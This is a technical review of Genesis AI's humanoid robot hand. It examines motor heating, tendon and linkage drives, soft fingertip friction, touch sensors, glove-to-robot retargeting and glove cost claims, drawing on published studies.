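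Published tests show that robot hands can overheat, as online anecdotes suggest. Zhu and colleagues hung 1.2 kg, a load of almost 12 newtons, from the index fingertip of their robotic hand. The finger lifted it, but the motor overheated shortly afterward. The same hand picked up about 9.5 kg in a whole-hand grip, which spreads the load over several fingers and brings it closer to the joints. A maker could truthfully advertise either figure as the hand's strength, even though the finger couldn't hold 1.2 kg for long.

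Research on other kinds of robots shows how stalled motors overheat. *The Open Ant* (2026), about a small legged research robot, reports an experiment with a load heavy enough to stop the joints while the motors kept pushing. One knee motor reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes. *Nori A3* (2026), about an inexpensive two-armed robot, explains how cheap servomotors burn out. When an obstacle keeps a joint from reaching its commanded position, the controller keeps raising the effort, and the resulting current heats the windings until they fail. That robot's software detects high current without movement and reduces the gripper's torque to a gentler hold.

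This remedy works for an object that needs only a light grip, but not for a jar lid or a heavy pan. Genesis also has to cool 20 motors packed into the volume of a human hand. Soft material covers the palm and fingers, and soft polymers usually conduct heat poorly. The metal structure may carry enough heat away toward the wrist, but Genesis has published no temperatures and no continuous grip force.

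### Tendons and linkages

Many designers avoid the shortage of space in the fingers by putting the motors in the forearm and pulling on the fingers with cables. The motors can then be longer and heavier, and the gear ratio can be lower.

1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026), the launch article for a household humanoid's tendon-driven hands, makes a strong case for this approach. 1X argues that at gear ratios of 100:1 or 200:1, friction absorbs contact forces before they reach the motor. Its own hands use roughly 5:1 to 15:1 and reach a peak torque of 2.6 N m at the finger's base joint, which would be about 29 newtons at the tip of a 90 mm finger. At 15:1, the motor has to supply 0.17 N m, about 60 times as much as the 3-watt motor in the example. That would be very hard to achieve inside a finger. 1X also says the hands run cool enough for continuous operation, but gives no temperatures or back-drive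 torque to compare with the measurements by Zhu and colleagues.

Tesla also recently moved the hand motors of its Optimus humanoid into the forearm, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. NASA's *Advanced Humanoid Robotic Hand Technologies* gives a different reason for keeping the motors out of the fingers and palm of Robonaut 2, a humanoid that NASA developed with General Motors. Doing so leaves room there for more sensors.

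Moving the motors to the forearm doesn't automatically make a hand easy to push back. Shadow's hand has its motors there, and they still have 131:1 gearboxes. Force sensors in the tendons help the hand yield by measuring how hard each cable is pulling and sending the readings to the controller.

The cables add friction of their own. *Identification and validation of the dynamic model of a tendon-driven anthropomorphic finger* (2024) models this friction as dependent on the cable's tension and its direction of movement. The standard formula for a cable sliding around a curve is

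tension at the joint = tension at the motor × e^(−μθ)

where μ is the friction coefficient and θ the total angle of the bends, in radians. With μ at 0.1 and bends that add up to 180 degrees, only 73 percent of the pull arrives. A 65-newton pull at the motor becomes 47 newtons at the joint. When something pushes the finger back, friction acts the other way, and the joint has to pull with 89 newtons before the cable moves. The estimate of contact force from motor current suffers accordingly, and the error changes as the wrist bends and alters θ.

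Cables also stretch and go slack, which makes joint angles less accurate until someone tightens the cables, though good designs can limit this. *ORCA* (2025) reports a tendon-driven hand that squeezed a plush toy 2,250 times in 2.5 hours without excessive slack, while fans beside the motors kept them from overheating. *Ruka-v2* (2026) reports that another tendon-driven hand's finger motors peaked at about 31 °C during five hours of continuous running. Neither test involved a hard, sustained grip, so the temperatures can't be compared with that of the MIDAS Hand's motor, which overheated during a fingertip lift. But a forearm has space for fans that wouldn't fit in a finger.

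Linkages replace the cables with rigid rods. Rods hardly stretch, and they can push as well as pull, whereas Shadow needs two tendons for each motor. Zhu and colleagues use a linkage to bend each finger's end joint together with its middle joint, and argue that this simplifies control and makes strong grips more reliable. However, the pivots have play, the rods need space to swing, and two joints driven by one motor can't move independently. Rods are also impractical over long distances, so the motors usually have to stay in the palm or fingers, where size and heat limit them much as they limit motors at the joints.

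A hand can also use a low gear ratio without filling the forearm with motors. *Development of a Novel Impedance-Controlled Quasi-Direct-Drive Robot Hand* (2023) describes a hand with motors in its base and a belt reduction of only 2.57:1. To make up for the low torque, two motors together drive each finger's joints. Like 1X's hand, it keeps its motors out of the fingers. If Genesis has fitted its motors into human-sized fingers, it probably uses a much higher ratio than either hand, and its back-drivability then depends on unusually low gear friction.

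The best argument for putting motors in the hand is practical. Zhu and colleagues contend that hands built this way are simpler to build, easier to repair and easier to simulate accurately than tendon hands. Replacing a finger on their hand takes less than 15 minutes and involves only a few screws and two connectors. The maker of the HX5-D20 advertises similarly easy finger swaps. A self-contained hand also attaches directly to the wrist of an ordinary robot arm, without a forearm module that lengthens the arm. This would suit Genesis, which bought the arms of its demonstration platform from a supplier.

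## Soft surfaces and the sense of touch

Whether an object slips, twists or breaks in a robot's grip depends on the surface of the fingers as well as the motors. Genesis AI gave its hand a soft covering "to mimic the soft-contact physics of human skin", for the same reason that it copied the joints. When a person picks up an egg, their fingertips flatten against the shell. A robot that repeats the motion with hard fingertips may drop the egg. Genesis has not published the material's thickness, hardness or friction, so any estimate of what the covering might add has to rely on the general physics of soft contact.

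### From a point to a patch

A hard fingertip touches a hard object at something close to a single point. Friction lets it pull the object sideways, up to a limit:

sideways force ≤ μ × pressing force

The coefficient of friction, μ, depends on the two surfaces. If each force is drawn as an arrow from the contact point, the forces a fingertip can apply without sliding fill a cone, which engineers call the friction cone. The sides of the cone lean 39 degrees from the perpendicular to the surface when μ is 0.8, and 17 degrees when μ is 0.3.

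Suppose two fingertips hold a 60 g egg from opposite sides. The egg weighs 0.06 × 9.81 = 0.59 newtons, so friction at each fingertip has to support about 0.29 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, plausible for a rubbery surface, each fingertip has to press with 0.29 / 0.8, or about 0.4 newtons. With a coefficient of 0.3, closer to smooth plastic, the force rises to about 1 newton. A real controller would add a safety margin to both forces.

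Two point contacts still leave the egg free to swing about the line between them. If the fingertips grip it 5 mm to one side of its center of gravity, it turns until the heavier side hangs underneath, however hard they press. A soft fingertip flattens into a patch, and friction across the patch resists the twist, as Huang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips*, explain. *Dual-Arm Box Manipulation via Online Inertial Estimation and Convex Wrench Optimization* (2026) derives the limit:

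largest twisting moment = μ × pressing force × effective radius

For a round patch under even pressure, the effective radius is about two-thirds of the patch's radius. *Simultaneous Contact-Rich Grasping and Locomotion via Distributed Optimization* (2022) uses this value for the fingers of a climbing robot.

Sliding and twisting draw on the same friction, so a fingertip can't reach both limits at once. A common approximation is an ellipse:

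(sideways force / its limit)² + (twisting moment / its limit)² ≤ 1

The weight of the off-center egg produces a moment of 0.59 N × 5 mm, or 2.9 newton-millimeters, and each fingertip takes half. With contact patches 5 mm in radius, each fingertip has to press with about 0.7 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.8, or 1.8 newtons at 0.3. Both forces are about 80 percent higher than for the centered egg. If the patches are only 1 mm in radius, the force rises to 2.8 newtons even at the higher friction.

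The patch also grows as the finger presses harder. *Modeling of contact mechanics and friction limit surfaces for soft fingers*, a study that tested rubber and silicone fingertips, found that the patch's radius is proportional to the pressing force raised to a power between 0 and 1/3. At 1/3, the value for ordinary elastic materials, pressing eight times as hard doubles the radius. This quadruples the area, so the average pressure only doubles.

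### What softness forgives

A force of 0.4 newtons on a patch 5 mm in radius produces an average pressure of about 5 kilopascals. The same force on a patch 1 mm in radius produces 25 times that pressure. An eggshell can withstand both pressures, but a raspberry may not.

A soft pad also makes position errors less harmful. With the software spring from the previous section set to 5 newton-meters per radian, an error of 1 degree at the knuckle makes a straight 90 mm finger press about 1 newton too hard. A pad that compresses by 1 mm for every half newton would reduce the excess to about 0.4 newtons. The pad also compresses before the software can react. If a hand's joints don't yield to a push, the pad may be the only part of the finger that does.

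This tolerance is most useful when the fingers must touch something besides the object. *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) tested a hand with partly soft fingers on ten kinds of grasp. An operator controlled the hand remotely and could see the objects but not feel them. Each kind of grasp succeeded in at least 80 percent of attempts. The easiest objects to grasp included a dollar bill and a flat disc, which bring the fingers into heavy contact with the surroundings.

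### Soft and hard fingers compared

In *CRAFT*, Lin, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared their own hand, which has flexible plastic joints, with the rigid LEAP Hand. They fitted both hands with the same motors, fixed the arm in a good position and had people control the fingers remotely. Each hand had ten trials per object.

| Object | Success with CRAFT | Success with LEAP Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 100% | 100% |
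| Egg | 90% | 40% |
| Raspberry | 100% | 60% |
| Corn chip | 100% | 60% |

CRAFT succeeded in 29 of 30 trials with the three small, fragile objects, and LEAP Hand in 16. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though ten trials per object are too few to establish a difference for any one of them. People using LEAP Hand also took more than twice as long to lift the wine glass, because they were afraid of breaking it.

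How much of this came from softness is harder to determine. LEAP Hand is bulkier, which hampered it even with a solid ball, and the participants knew how the two hands differed. Much of CRAFT's give is also in its joints, while Genesis describes a soft covering. Only the egg result relates directly to the surface, since Lin and colleagues attribute it to compliant materials that enlarged the contact area.

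*TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of touch sensors on two-fingered grippers, provides a cleaner test of the surface. As a control, the team trained the robots on camera images alone, so the sensors served only as fingertip pads. With soft, high-friction pads, the robots picked up and placed a can in 81 percent of attempts, against 63 percent with slippery ones. The 81 percent seems to leave out a silicone sensor that the paper also lists as high-friction. Including it would lower the figure to about 74 percent.

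The soft pads did worse than the slippery pad when the robot had to turn a container while keeping it on the table, succeeding in 35 percent of attempts compared with 60 percent. The container needed to slip a little, but the soft pads lifted it or held it too firmly. *The Quadruped Soft Tail* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for grippers on a robot that checks surfaces for contamination. Soft fingers were much better at picking up a cleaning wipe, since the robot could press them into the floor without risk, but a rigid gripper was better at picking up a gasket.

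Genesis's combination of a soft covering and motor-driven joints is probably better than an entirely soft hand. *High-DoF Dexterous Soft Hand With an Enhanced Thumb-Palm Composite Design* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand with air-driven soft fingers, a silicone skin and two rigid motorized joints at the base of the thumb. Pulling a 60 mm ball out of its grasp took 11.3 newtons with the rigid joints engaged and 5.2 newtons without them.

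### The costs of a soft skin

With a soft pad, the joint angles no longer show exactly where the object is. Under a force of 1 newton, the pad in the earlier example compresses by 2 mm, twice the error that Genesis's pipetting task allows. Biagiotti and Tiezzi add that soft pads make it difficult to hold an object stiffly and accurately, and that the pads are hard to model because their behavior changes with time and isn't proportional to the load. A robot needs a camera or touch sensors to detect a screwdriver shifting in its fingers and correct for it, as a person can do by feel.

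Better software can recover much of the lost accuracy. *KineSoft* (2025) describes a hand with fully soft fingers, which is much harder to control than a padded one. In 20 trials, a controller that tracked the shape of the fingers unscrewed a bottle 85 percent of the time. Another controller, trained on the same demonstrations, only matched the strain readings inside the fingers and never succeeded.

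Soft contact is also difficult to simulate. The *Soft Fingers* page of the manual for GraspIt!, a grasp simulator, describes a shortcut that approximates the resistance to twisting without computing how the fingertip deforms. Lin and colleagues left soft-body physics out of their simulation because soft materials don't reliably behave the same way in simulation as in reality. A more skin-like surface makes it easier for the hand to copy people, but the difficulty of simulating it could be a problem for Genesis, which relies heavily on simulation to evaluate GENE-26.5.

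There is less evidence about wear than about the other drawbacks of soft surfaces. After Yang and colleagues ran their hand through 1,000 cycles, the range of motion had shrunk by 0.3 percent for a soft finger and 1.8 percent for the thumb assembly. But a robot that grasps something every ten seconds reaches 1,000 cycles in under three hours, and the test did not measure how the skin wears when it rubs against cardboard or sharp metal.

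Cleaning would matter in the kitchens, laboratories and hospitals where Genesis wants its robots to work. Texture that improves grip also traps food, and oil or egg white on the fingertips lowers friction. If the coefficient of friction, μ, falls from 0.8 to 0.3, a grip of 0.4 newtons that was barely enough to hold the egg will let it slip. Disposable gloves solve the hygiene problem, but friction then depends on the glove instead of the fingertip.

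### How robots sense touch

A soft surface and a touch sensor are easiest to design together. According to an interview from ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, a sensor that is too rigid can distort the force it is supposed to measure, but a soft one still has to be durable and consistent. Zorin and colleagues tested six sensors of four basic types, including these:

| Sensor | How it works | What it detects | Price |
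|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure array | Pressure changes the electrical resistance at each of 384 points | Where and how hard something presses, but not sideways force | $35 |
| Camera-based sensor | A camera behind a soft membrane films how it deforms | Shape of the contact, pressure and sideways force | $965 |
| Magnetic sensor | Chips measure how far magnets in a soft body move | Pressure and sideways force at a few points | $35 |
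| Contact microphone | A disc under the surface picks up vibrations | Impacts and slipping, but not steady pressure or location | $27 |

A pressure array is thin enough to wrap around a finger or sew into a glove. The one in the table responds to forces from 0.2 to 10 newtons, so a gentle grip on an egg is near the bottom of its range. Its resting reading also drifted over an hour of repeated pressing. A camera-based sensor provides far more detail, in an image of 320 by 240 pixels. It can also show the membrane being dragged sideways, a sign that the object may be about to slip. But the camera needs a rigid housing and some distance from the membrane, and a human-sized fingertip has little room for either.

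Researchers have nonetheless built a robotic hand, the F-TAC Hand, that can feel details as small as 0.1 mm across 70 percent of its surface, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Robotic hand with human-like touch set to revolutionise dexterous manipulation*. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2025) reports that in 600 real-world trials, the hand significantly outperformed versions of the system that didn't use touch.

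### How much touch improves manipulation

To measure the value of touch itself, Zorin and colleagues trained two controllers for each sensor on the same 50 or 60 human demonstrations, and withheld the touch readings from one of them. Both controllers used the same fingertips, so friction can't explain the difference between them. Adding up the results across sensors gives:

| Task | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
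|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a can that may be empty or heavy | 83 of 120 | 94 of 120 |
| Insert a plug whose prongs the camera can't see | 6 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Turn a container without lifting it off the table | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Touch helped most when the robot had to respond to contact during the movement. Without touch, the robot typically put the plug in the wrong place, pushed lightly and let go, whereas with it, the robot slid the plug along the socket until the prongs went at least partly in. In the can task, controllers with touch closed the gripper by different amounts for light and heavy cans, while those without it closed it by an average amount. The gain was small, though, and the camera-based sensor made the results slightly worse.

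Touch sensing also largely solved the soft pads' problem with turning the container. It raised their success rate from 35 percent to 75 percent, close to the slippery pad's 80 percent with touch sensing. So a soft, grippy hand needs touch sensors more than a slippery one does, at least when an object has to slide within the grip.

More detailed sensors did not do noticeably better than simple ones in these tasks. This agrees with an earlier experiment at the University of California, San Diego, described in Scientific American's *New Robot Hand Works by Feel, Not Sight*. A four-fingered hand with 16 contact sensors, which cost about $12 each and registered only whether something was touching them, could rotate unfamiliar objects by feel. *Why Look at It at All* (2026) reports that a hand with soft fingertips and a one-directional force sensor in each grasped 18 kinds of object without a camera,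 with 98.3 percent success. Detailed sensing may still matter for finer work. Zorin and colleagues used two-fingered grippers on fairly coarse tasks, and they caution that their study doesn't settle the question for dexterous ones.

### Which Genesis hardware has touch sensors

In May 2026, Genesis described touch sensors only in its data glove, where they record what the wearer feels while working. The press release says the glove has "tactile-sensing electronic skin", and the technical post mentions dense touch sensing across the whole hand.

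Genesis disclosed no touch sensors in Genesis Hand 1.0. Its post lists touch signals from the glove as training data, but lists only "controls" from robots. GENE-26.5 can accept touch as an input, but Genesis designed it to cope with missing inputs, so this doesn't show that any robot hand supplied touch data. The hand may still have had touch sensors, since Genesis left out many other specifications too.

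Genesis wrote in the post that the glove's "interface can be shared seamlessly between human and robotic hand". This could mean that the robot can wear the same sensing skin, or only that data from the two hands has the same format. If the robot wears the skin over its fingers, the skin's outer surface would touch the object, so its friction would matter more than that of the soft material underneath.

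Some coverage includes details that Genesis had not published. AI CERTs' *Genesis Hand Signals Next Wave for Humanoid Robots* lists "high-rate tactile arrays across fingertips" among the hand's specifications. It gives no source, and the page carries a notice that some of its content may be AI-generated, so it is not good evidence that the hand has these sensors.

The first credible report of sensors in a Genesis hand came in June 2026. According to Humanoid Guide's summary, Forbes reported that each of Eno's hands has an onboard camera and tactile sensors. Genesis AI's announcement of Eno and its product page, *Eno* (2026), mention neither. TechEBlog's *Genesis AI Eno General Purpose Robot* describes miniature cameras and touch sensors in the fingertips and palms, but this looks like a loose retelling of the same report.

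The onboard camera is probably an ordinary one that watches the object up close, which would be useful on a robot without a head. It isn't necessarily a camera-based touch sensor, and the summary lists it separately from the tactile sensors. The type of tactile sensor could affect what the hand can do, but the summary doesn't specify it. When Zorin and colleagues gave their container-turning robots only one kind of force reading, the robots succeeded more often with sideways force than with pressure (70 versus 40 percent with the camera-based sensor, and 90 versus 70 percent with the magnetic one). If Eno's hands have simple pressure arrays, they lack the sideways-force signal that worked better in those tests.

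## From a worn glove to the robot's fingers

Genesis AI made its hand the size of a human one so that recordings of people at work could drive it. The robot doesn't have the glove wearer's muscles or skin, so it needs more than an accurate recording of finger movements.

### From a day's work to a joint angle

The process starts with a person doing their job in a pair of gloves. The gloves are thin and wireless and include a camera, according to TechRadar, and the wearer has another camera on their head. Genesis AI describes the finger tracking as "EMF-based", which most likely refers to an electromagnetic field. Trackers of this kind usually have a transmitter that produces a weak magnetic field and small coils on the fingers that measure it. Software calculates each coil's position from the field's strength and direction.

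The field passes through most materials, so the tracker can follow a finger hidden from a camera behind a bowl. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, reports that commercial electromagnetic gloves track 25 joints 120 times per second, but lose accuracy near metal and motors and need calibration on site. Genesis wants people to wear its glove in workplaces, where frying pans, centrifuges and cable bundles could disturb the field. It has not published the glove's accuracy.

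The system also has to track the wrist. If the measured wrist angle is off by 1 degree, a fingertip 180 mm away appears about 3 mm from its true position, however well the glove tracks the fingers. Pei identifies wrist position as the main source of noise in recorded movements. Genesis hasn't said how it measures wrist position.

The glove also records touch, but Genesis hasn't said at how many points. MATRIX's rival gloves each record it at between 360 and 860 points, according to Gasgoo's *MATRIX Releases Full Series of Data Collection Gloves* (2026).

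Future systems may not need a glove to track the fingers. *MIT researchers made a wristband to teach robots how to do housework* (Ngowi, 2026) describes a band that takes ultrasound images of the muscles and tendons in the wrist. Software uses these images to estimate 22 degrees of freedom in the hand. In demonstrations with eight volunteers, a robot hand mirrored their gestures within 120 milliseconds. The band leaves the fingers bare, but it has no sensors where they touch an object.

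Software converts each hand position the glove records into target angles for the robot's joints. GENE-26.5 learns from glove recordings together with first-person and internet video. By May 2026, Genesis had collected more than 200,000 hours from these sources, but it didn't say how many came from gloves. Genesis then uses a small amount of data from the robot to adapt the model to the hardware.

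### Retargeting as an optimization

The conversion from human hand positions to robot joint angles is the retargeting step that Genesis hopes to simplify. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Retargeting*, describe the formula behind most recent systems. With the joint limits written out, it is:

minimize over q: Σ ‖αᵢ hᵢ − rᵢ(q)‖² + λ ‖q − q_previous‖²

subject to q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max

Here q is the list of robot joint angles. Each hᵢ is an arrow on the human hand, for example from the wrist to a fingertip, and rᵢ(q) is the matching arrow on the robot, computed from q by forward kinematics. αᵢ scales the human arrow to the robot's size. The second term, weighted by λ, discourages sudden jumps from the previous position.

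Systems typically match about ten arrows. Each has three coordinates, which makes 30 numbers to match with 20 joints, so the software can usually match them only approximately. A hand with exactly the wearer's proportions and joints would avoid this, because the wearer's own joint angles would match every arrow.

A pinch shows what goes wrong when proportions differ. The illustrative finger from earlier has segments of 45, 25 and 20 mm. With the palm facing down and the joints bent by 40, 50 and 30 degrees, starting at the knuckle, the fingertip is 24 mm in front of the knuckle and 71 mm below it. In this example, the thumb meets it there, pad to pad.

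If a robot has the same thumb as the person but a finger 10 percent longer, copying the person's angles puts its fingertip 7.5 mm from where the person's was. That leaves a gap of 5.7 mm between the pads, which are also 4.9 mm out of line. If the robot's finger is 10 percent shorter instead, the same angles would put its tip 5.7 mm inside the thumb, so the two collide.

Retargeting can close this pinch by bending the longer finger's joints about 31, 73 and 15 degrees. The finger then reaches the thumb with its last segment at the original angle, so the contact is right even though the joint angles no longer match the person's.

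If the robot's thumb and palm were also 10 percent larger, the copied angles would close the pinch without correction. But angles that fit a person's fingers around a 50 mm jar would leave the robot's fingers 55 mm apart, too far apart to grip it. For copied angles to work in both cases, the robot hand must therefore match the human hand in size as well as proportions.

Scaling the whole human hand by a single factor doesn't solve the problem for a robot with different proportions. *RAPID Hand* (2025) reports testing four factors, none of which worked for every gesture. The smaller ones left the longer fingers short of their targets, and the larger ones extended the fingers too far and still left gaps between thumb and finger.

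A better approach is to include the arrow from the thumb tip to the fingertip, because its length in a closed pinch is zero at any scale. Yin and colleagues use a similar rule that brings two robot fingertips together whenever the person's are within about a centimeter of each other. They also drop the scaling factors, because the regions that human and robot fingertips can reach differ in shape as well as size. Their software learns to move each robot fingertip in the same direction as the human one and to use the robot's full range.

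They tested it by having people remotely control a robot arm fitted with an Allegro Hand. The robot grasped the object on the first attempt 87.5 percent of the time and took 3.2 seconds. With two versions of the standard formula, it succeeded 55 and 42.5 percent of the time and took 9.0 and 19.3 seconds. The software can convert 1,000 hand positions per second, and a new user needs less than five minutes of calibration. Since good retargeting is already fast, Genesis would mainly gain accuracy by avoiding it.

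### Testing the 1:1:1 claim

In its press release, Genesis AI claimed a "1:1:1 mapping" between the glove, the wearer's hand and the robot hand. In its technical post, the company described the transfer of information from human demonstrations as "near-lossless". Matching the hands' sizes removes real errors. If the robot's finger segments are as long as the wearer's, the gap and the collision in the pinch example disappear, every scaling factor becomes 1, and scissors that fit the person also fit the robot.

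But a robot hand of one size can't match the hands of everyone who teaches it. Pei reports that the wearable hand exoskeleton described in *DexEXO* (2026) fits hands from 140 to 217 mm long. A robot hand 190 mm long would be 36 percent longer than the smallest and 12 percent shorter than the largest. Genesis would need to correct for the difference individually for most wearers, which is a simple form of retargeting.

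Genesis can't easily avoid this by choosing only wearers with suitable hands, because variety among wearers seems to help. Pei describes results from the company behind Liber-0, a robot model that also learns from gloves. Spreading the same number of glove demonstrations over 100 people instead of one raised the robot's score from 12.7 to 40.1.

The joints don't fully match either. If all 20 of the robot's joints are in its digits, it can't fold its palm as a person does to bring the thumb and little finger together, so it has to make that contact another way, if it can at all. The retargeting software then has to preserve either the fingertip positions or the joint angles.

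The most serious problem is force. When a person squeezes a bottle, the glove records where the bottle stopped their fingers. A robot that moves its fingers to that position will touch the bottle without gripping it. Under the spring rule described earlier, with a stiffness of 5 newton-meters per radian, a straight 90 mm finger that presses with 10 newtons needs a target about 10 degrees beyond the surface, and that extra angle can't be determined from finger positions alone. *RealDexUMI* (2026) makes a related criticism of exoskeletons, that they record the state of the human hand and not the commands a robot hand would need to reproduce it.

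Genesis's touch sensors can supply part of the missing information, but Genesis hasn't said what they measure. If they measure only pressure, they miss the sideways forces that hold up a bottle. The model also has to relate the glove's readings to the robot's touch readings or motor torque. Pei describes TactAlign, a system that translates touch signals between a glove and a robot hand. It can screw in a light bulb without practice on the robot. Without the translation, its average success rate fell to 28 percent.

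Contact can also spoil the position data. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *SEED-UMI* that mappings calibrated with the hand moving freely become less accurate when it touches something. For example, a glove can shift on the skin while the fingertip flattens. They have the human and the robot wear the same exoskeleton, so that the same sensors measure both. Genesis may have something similar in mind when it says that human and robot hands can share its glove interface. But an electromagnetic tracker would be difficult to use on a robot hand with 20 motors inside it, so Genesis would probably have to rely on the robot's own joint sensors.

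The robot also moves with its own delay. At 28 cm per second, a fingertip that follows its target 20 milliseconds late is 5.6 mm behind. Genesis AI acknowledges in its technical post that human recordings don't reflect the robot's dynamics, which vary with speed, load and contact. It cut the delay in the demonstration platform's arms but has published no delay figure for the new hand.

Genesis also hasn't published any measurement of the transfer from glove to hand, so no figure in millimeters, newtons or task success supports the term "near-lossless." A simple test would be to record several people with different hands pinching and squeezing a set of objects, replay the recordings on the robot, and measure the errors in fingertip position and force. A more useful test would be to train the same model twice, once with directly copied angles and once with good retargeting, and compare the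 results.

The claim that a matched hand removes the need for *complex* retargeting is plausible, since a small correction for each wearer may be enough. The "near-lossless" claim could be roughly true of fingers moving in the air, at least for a wearer whose hands match the robot's, but it is hard to believe for a firm grip, where much of the important information is force.

### Does the robot hand have to resemble a human one?

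Some evidence supports Genesis's approach. Pei reports that a robot with a human-like wrist and camera placement scored 28.3 points higher than a conventional arm when both learned from the same Liber-0 glove data. In another comparison, 10,000 hours of glove data were more useful than 2 million hours of internet video. These are the company's own results, and the first comparison changed the wrist and cameras, so it doesn't show how much human-sized fingers help.

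Robots with quite different hands can learn from people too. According to Pei, EgoScale trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, then on about 50 hours of human data aligned with the robot and 4 hours of robot data. This raised average success by 54 percent over a model without such pretraining, and the skills transferred to a three-fingered hand. OmniHOI transferred human movements from video to five hands with between 6 and 22 degrees of freedom. Its success rates ranged from 39 to 89 percent, compared with at most 31 percent for earlier methods.

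Other researchers adapt the recording device to the robot. *DexUMI* (2025) describes an exoskeleton that limits the wearer to movements the robot hand can make, and software that edits the human hand out of the images. The method works even for an underactuated hand. *DEX-PHD* (2026) describes a handheld device that contains the robot hand, which avoids finger retargeting, and *RealDexUMI* describes strapping the robot hand to the person. *DexWild* (2025) instead records ordinary human hand movements with a glove and palm cameras, and combines them with a smaller set of robot demonstrations.

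| Study | What the person wears | Average success | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DexUMI* | Exoskeleton designed for the robot hand | 86% | Two different robot hands |
| Yu and colleagues | Exoskeleton that the robot also wears | 70% | Five tasks with heavy contact |
| *RealDexUMI* | The robot hand itself | 88.75% | Eight tasks |
| *DexWild* | Glove with palm cameras | 68.5% | Unfamiliar environments |

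The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by these percentages. Still, *RealDexUMI* got its result with a hand that has 11 joints and only 6 motors, compared with Genesis's 20. The same hand recorded the demonstrations and performed the tasks, yet the success rate fell to 70 percent without touch data, so perfectly matched geometry evidently isn't enough for some tasks.

A cook or mechanic can't work normally while wearing a robot hand, and the recordings suit only that hand's design. Genesis's glove is much better for collecting data during ordinary work, and the company could in principle reuse the glove's recordings for a later hand.

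Recent retargeting research also prioritizes contact over hand shape. Pei describes a method that preserves which part of each finger touches which part of the object, and in what order. Together with training in simulation, it raised the success rate for one-handed movements from 7.3 to 59.3 percent and transferred one set of human recordings to four robot hands. A human-sized hand should make the right contacts easier to reproduce, but the robot may still need this kind of correction when its fingers land a few millimeters off.

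This suggests that a robot hand's resemblance to a human hand makes human data more useful but isn't required to use it. Nor does resemblance remove the need for robot data. Pei reports that UniDex, which converts human video for eight robot hands, had almost no success without robot demonstrations. *DexWild* found that adding human data to robot data nearly quadrupled success in unfamiliar environments. But according to Pei, two human demonstrations for each robot demonstration worked better than five.

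### What the glove saves

Genesis has compared the glove's cost with several alternatives. Its press release describes the glove's hardware as 100 times cheaper than "typical options", without naming them. Vivian Sun told TechRadar that the gloves would be 50 times cheaper than the next thing in the industry and 100 times cheaper than teleoperation. The Next Web's *Genesis AI thinks the humanoid hype is wrong* gives the company's price as roughly $300 a pair, about 100 times less than a conventional teleoperation setup.

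A hundred times $300 is $30,000. Prices that Pei collected show what that could buy:

| Equipment | Price | Multiple of $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of electromagnetic research gloves | $5,000–6,300 | 17–21 |
| Pair with touch feedback for the wearer | $7,500–9,700 | 25–32 |
| Low-cost teleoperation system for two arms and hands | $7,000 | 23 |
| The same system with the two robot arms and hands | $28,000 | 93 |

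The factor of 100 is therefore realistic if it includes the robot that the operator controls. Compared with these gloves alone, the saving is closer to a factor of 20 or 30. Genesis's price isn't unique, since Pei lists a glove from Sunday Robotics, which also makes a matching robot hand, at about $200.

Cheaper hardware doesn't make the data cheaper by the same factor, because someone still has to pay the wearer. Pei cites rough industry estimates for China of 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $70 to $140) per hour for teleoperation and 100 to 200 yuan for recording first-person video, about a fifth as much. The Next Web mentions a reported teleoperation cost of up to $6,000 per hour, more than 40 times the upper Chinese estimate, but gives no breakdown. If people wear the glove during work they are already paid for, the extra labor cost could be very low, which may matter more than the price of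 the glove.

Genesis also says that the glove collected data up to five times as efficiently as traditional teleoperation, with better quality. The figure comes from internal testing, and the company hasn't described the tasks, the number of people or how it decided which recordings were usable. Figures for other systems make it plausible, though. Pei gives a factor of 4.6 for *DexWild* and between 2.4 and 8, depending on the task, for DEXOP, in which the wearer's exoskeleton mechanically moves a robot hand. Yu and colleagues report a factor of 3.0 over teleoperation with an exoskeleton.

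UniDex's results suggest that two human demonstrations are about as useful as one robot demonstration. At that rate, a fivefold gain in recording speed would yield the equivalent of only about 2.5 times as much robot data per hour. Genesis would expect a better rate from a hand that closely matches the wearer's. Publishing the rate for Genesis Hand 1.0 would be a good way to support the 1:1:1 claim.

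## What the demonstrations show about precision and coordination

The May 2026 task videos, and some success rates that Genesis gave Business Insider, show what a robot can do after training on human recordings. All this evidence comes from the demonstration platform, not Genesis Hand 1.0.

Genesis AI assesses manipulation along five axes. Spatial precision is how accurately the robot has to place its contacts, objects or tools. Temporal composition is when and how fast it has to act. Contact richness is the number and variety of simultaneous contacts, and contact coordination is how tightly the robot has to synchronize them. Tool-mediated interaction is using one object to act on another. Genesis uses the axes to choose tasks and attaches no units to them, so they help describe a task but can't be used to rank two robots.

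The company says that one model with a single set of weights performed every task except the piano playing, and that the videos run at real speed.

### Pipetting and the 1 cm cap

The laboratory task demands the most spatial precision. The robot picks up a pipette, pushes it into a disposable tip, moves liquid from a beaker to a tube and ejects the tip. It screws a 1 cm cap onto the tube, opens a centrifuge by nudging a small button, and places the tube in the rotor. It also shifts the pipette in its hand to hang it back on the rack.

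Much of this precision has to come from the arm. Once the fingers hold the pipette firmly, the arm and wrist aim it, and the fingers only have to keep it from tilting, which is still difficult. If the lower end of the pipette is 150 mm from the grip, a 1-degree tilt moves it by 2.6 mm, enough to miss a narrow opening unless the robot uses its cameras to correct the error.

Screwing on the cap depends more on the fingers, which have to keep it level so that the threads engage. A quarter turn moves the rim of a 1 cm cap by about 8 mm, which two fingertips can do by rolling past each other. A full turn takes several such strokes or help from the wrist, and Genesis doesn't say which the robot used. Shifting the pipette is the clearest example of finger work in the task, because the arm alone can't change how an object sits in the hand.

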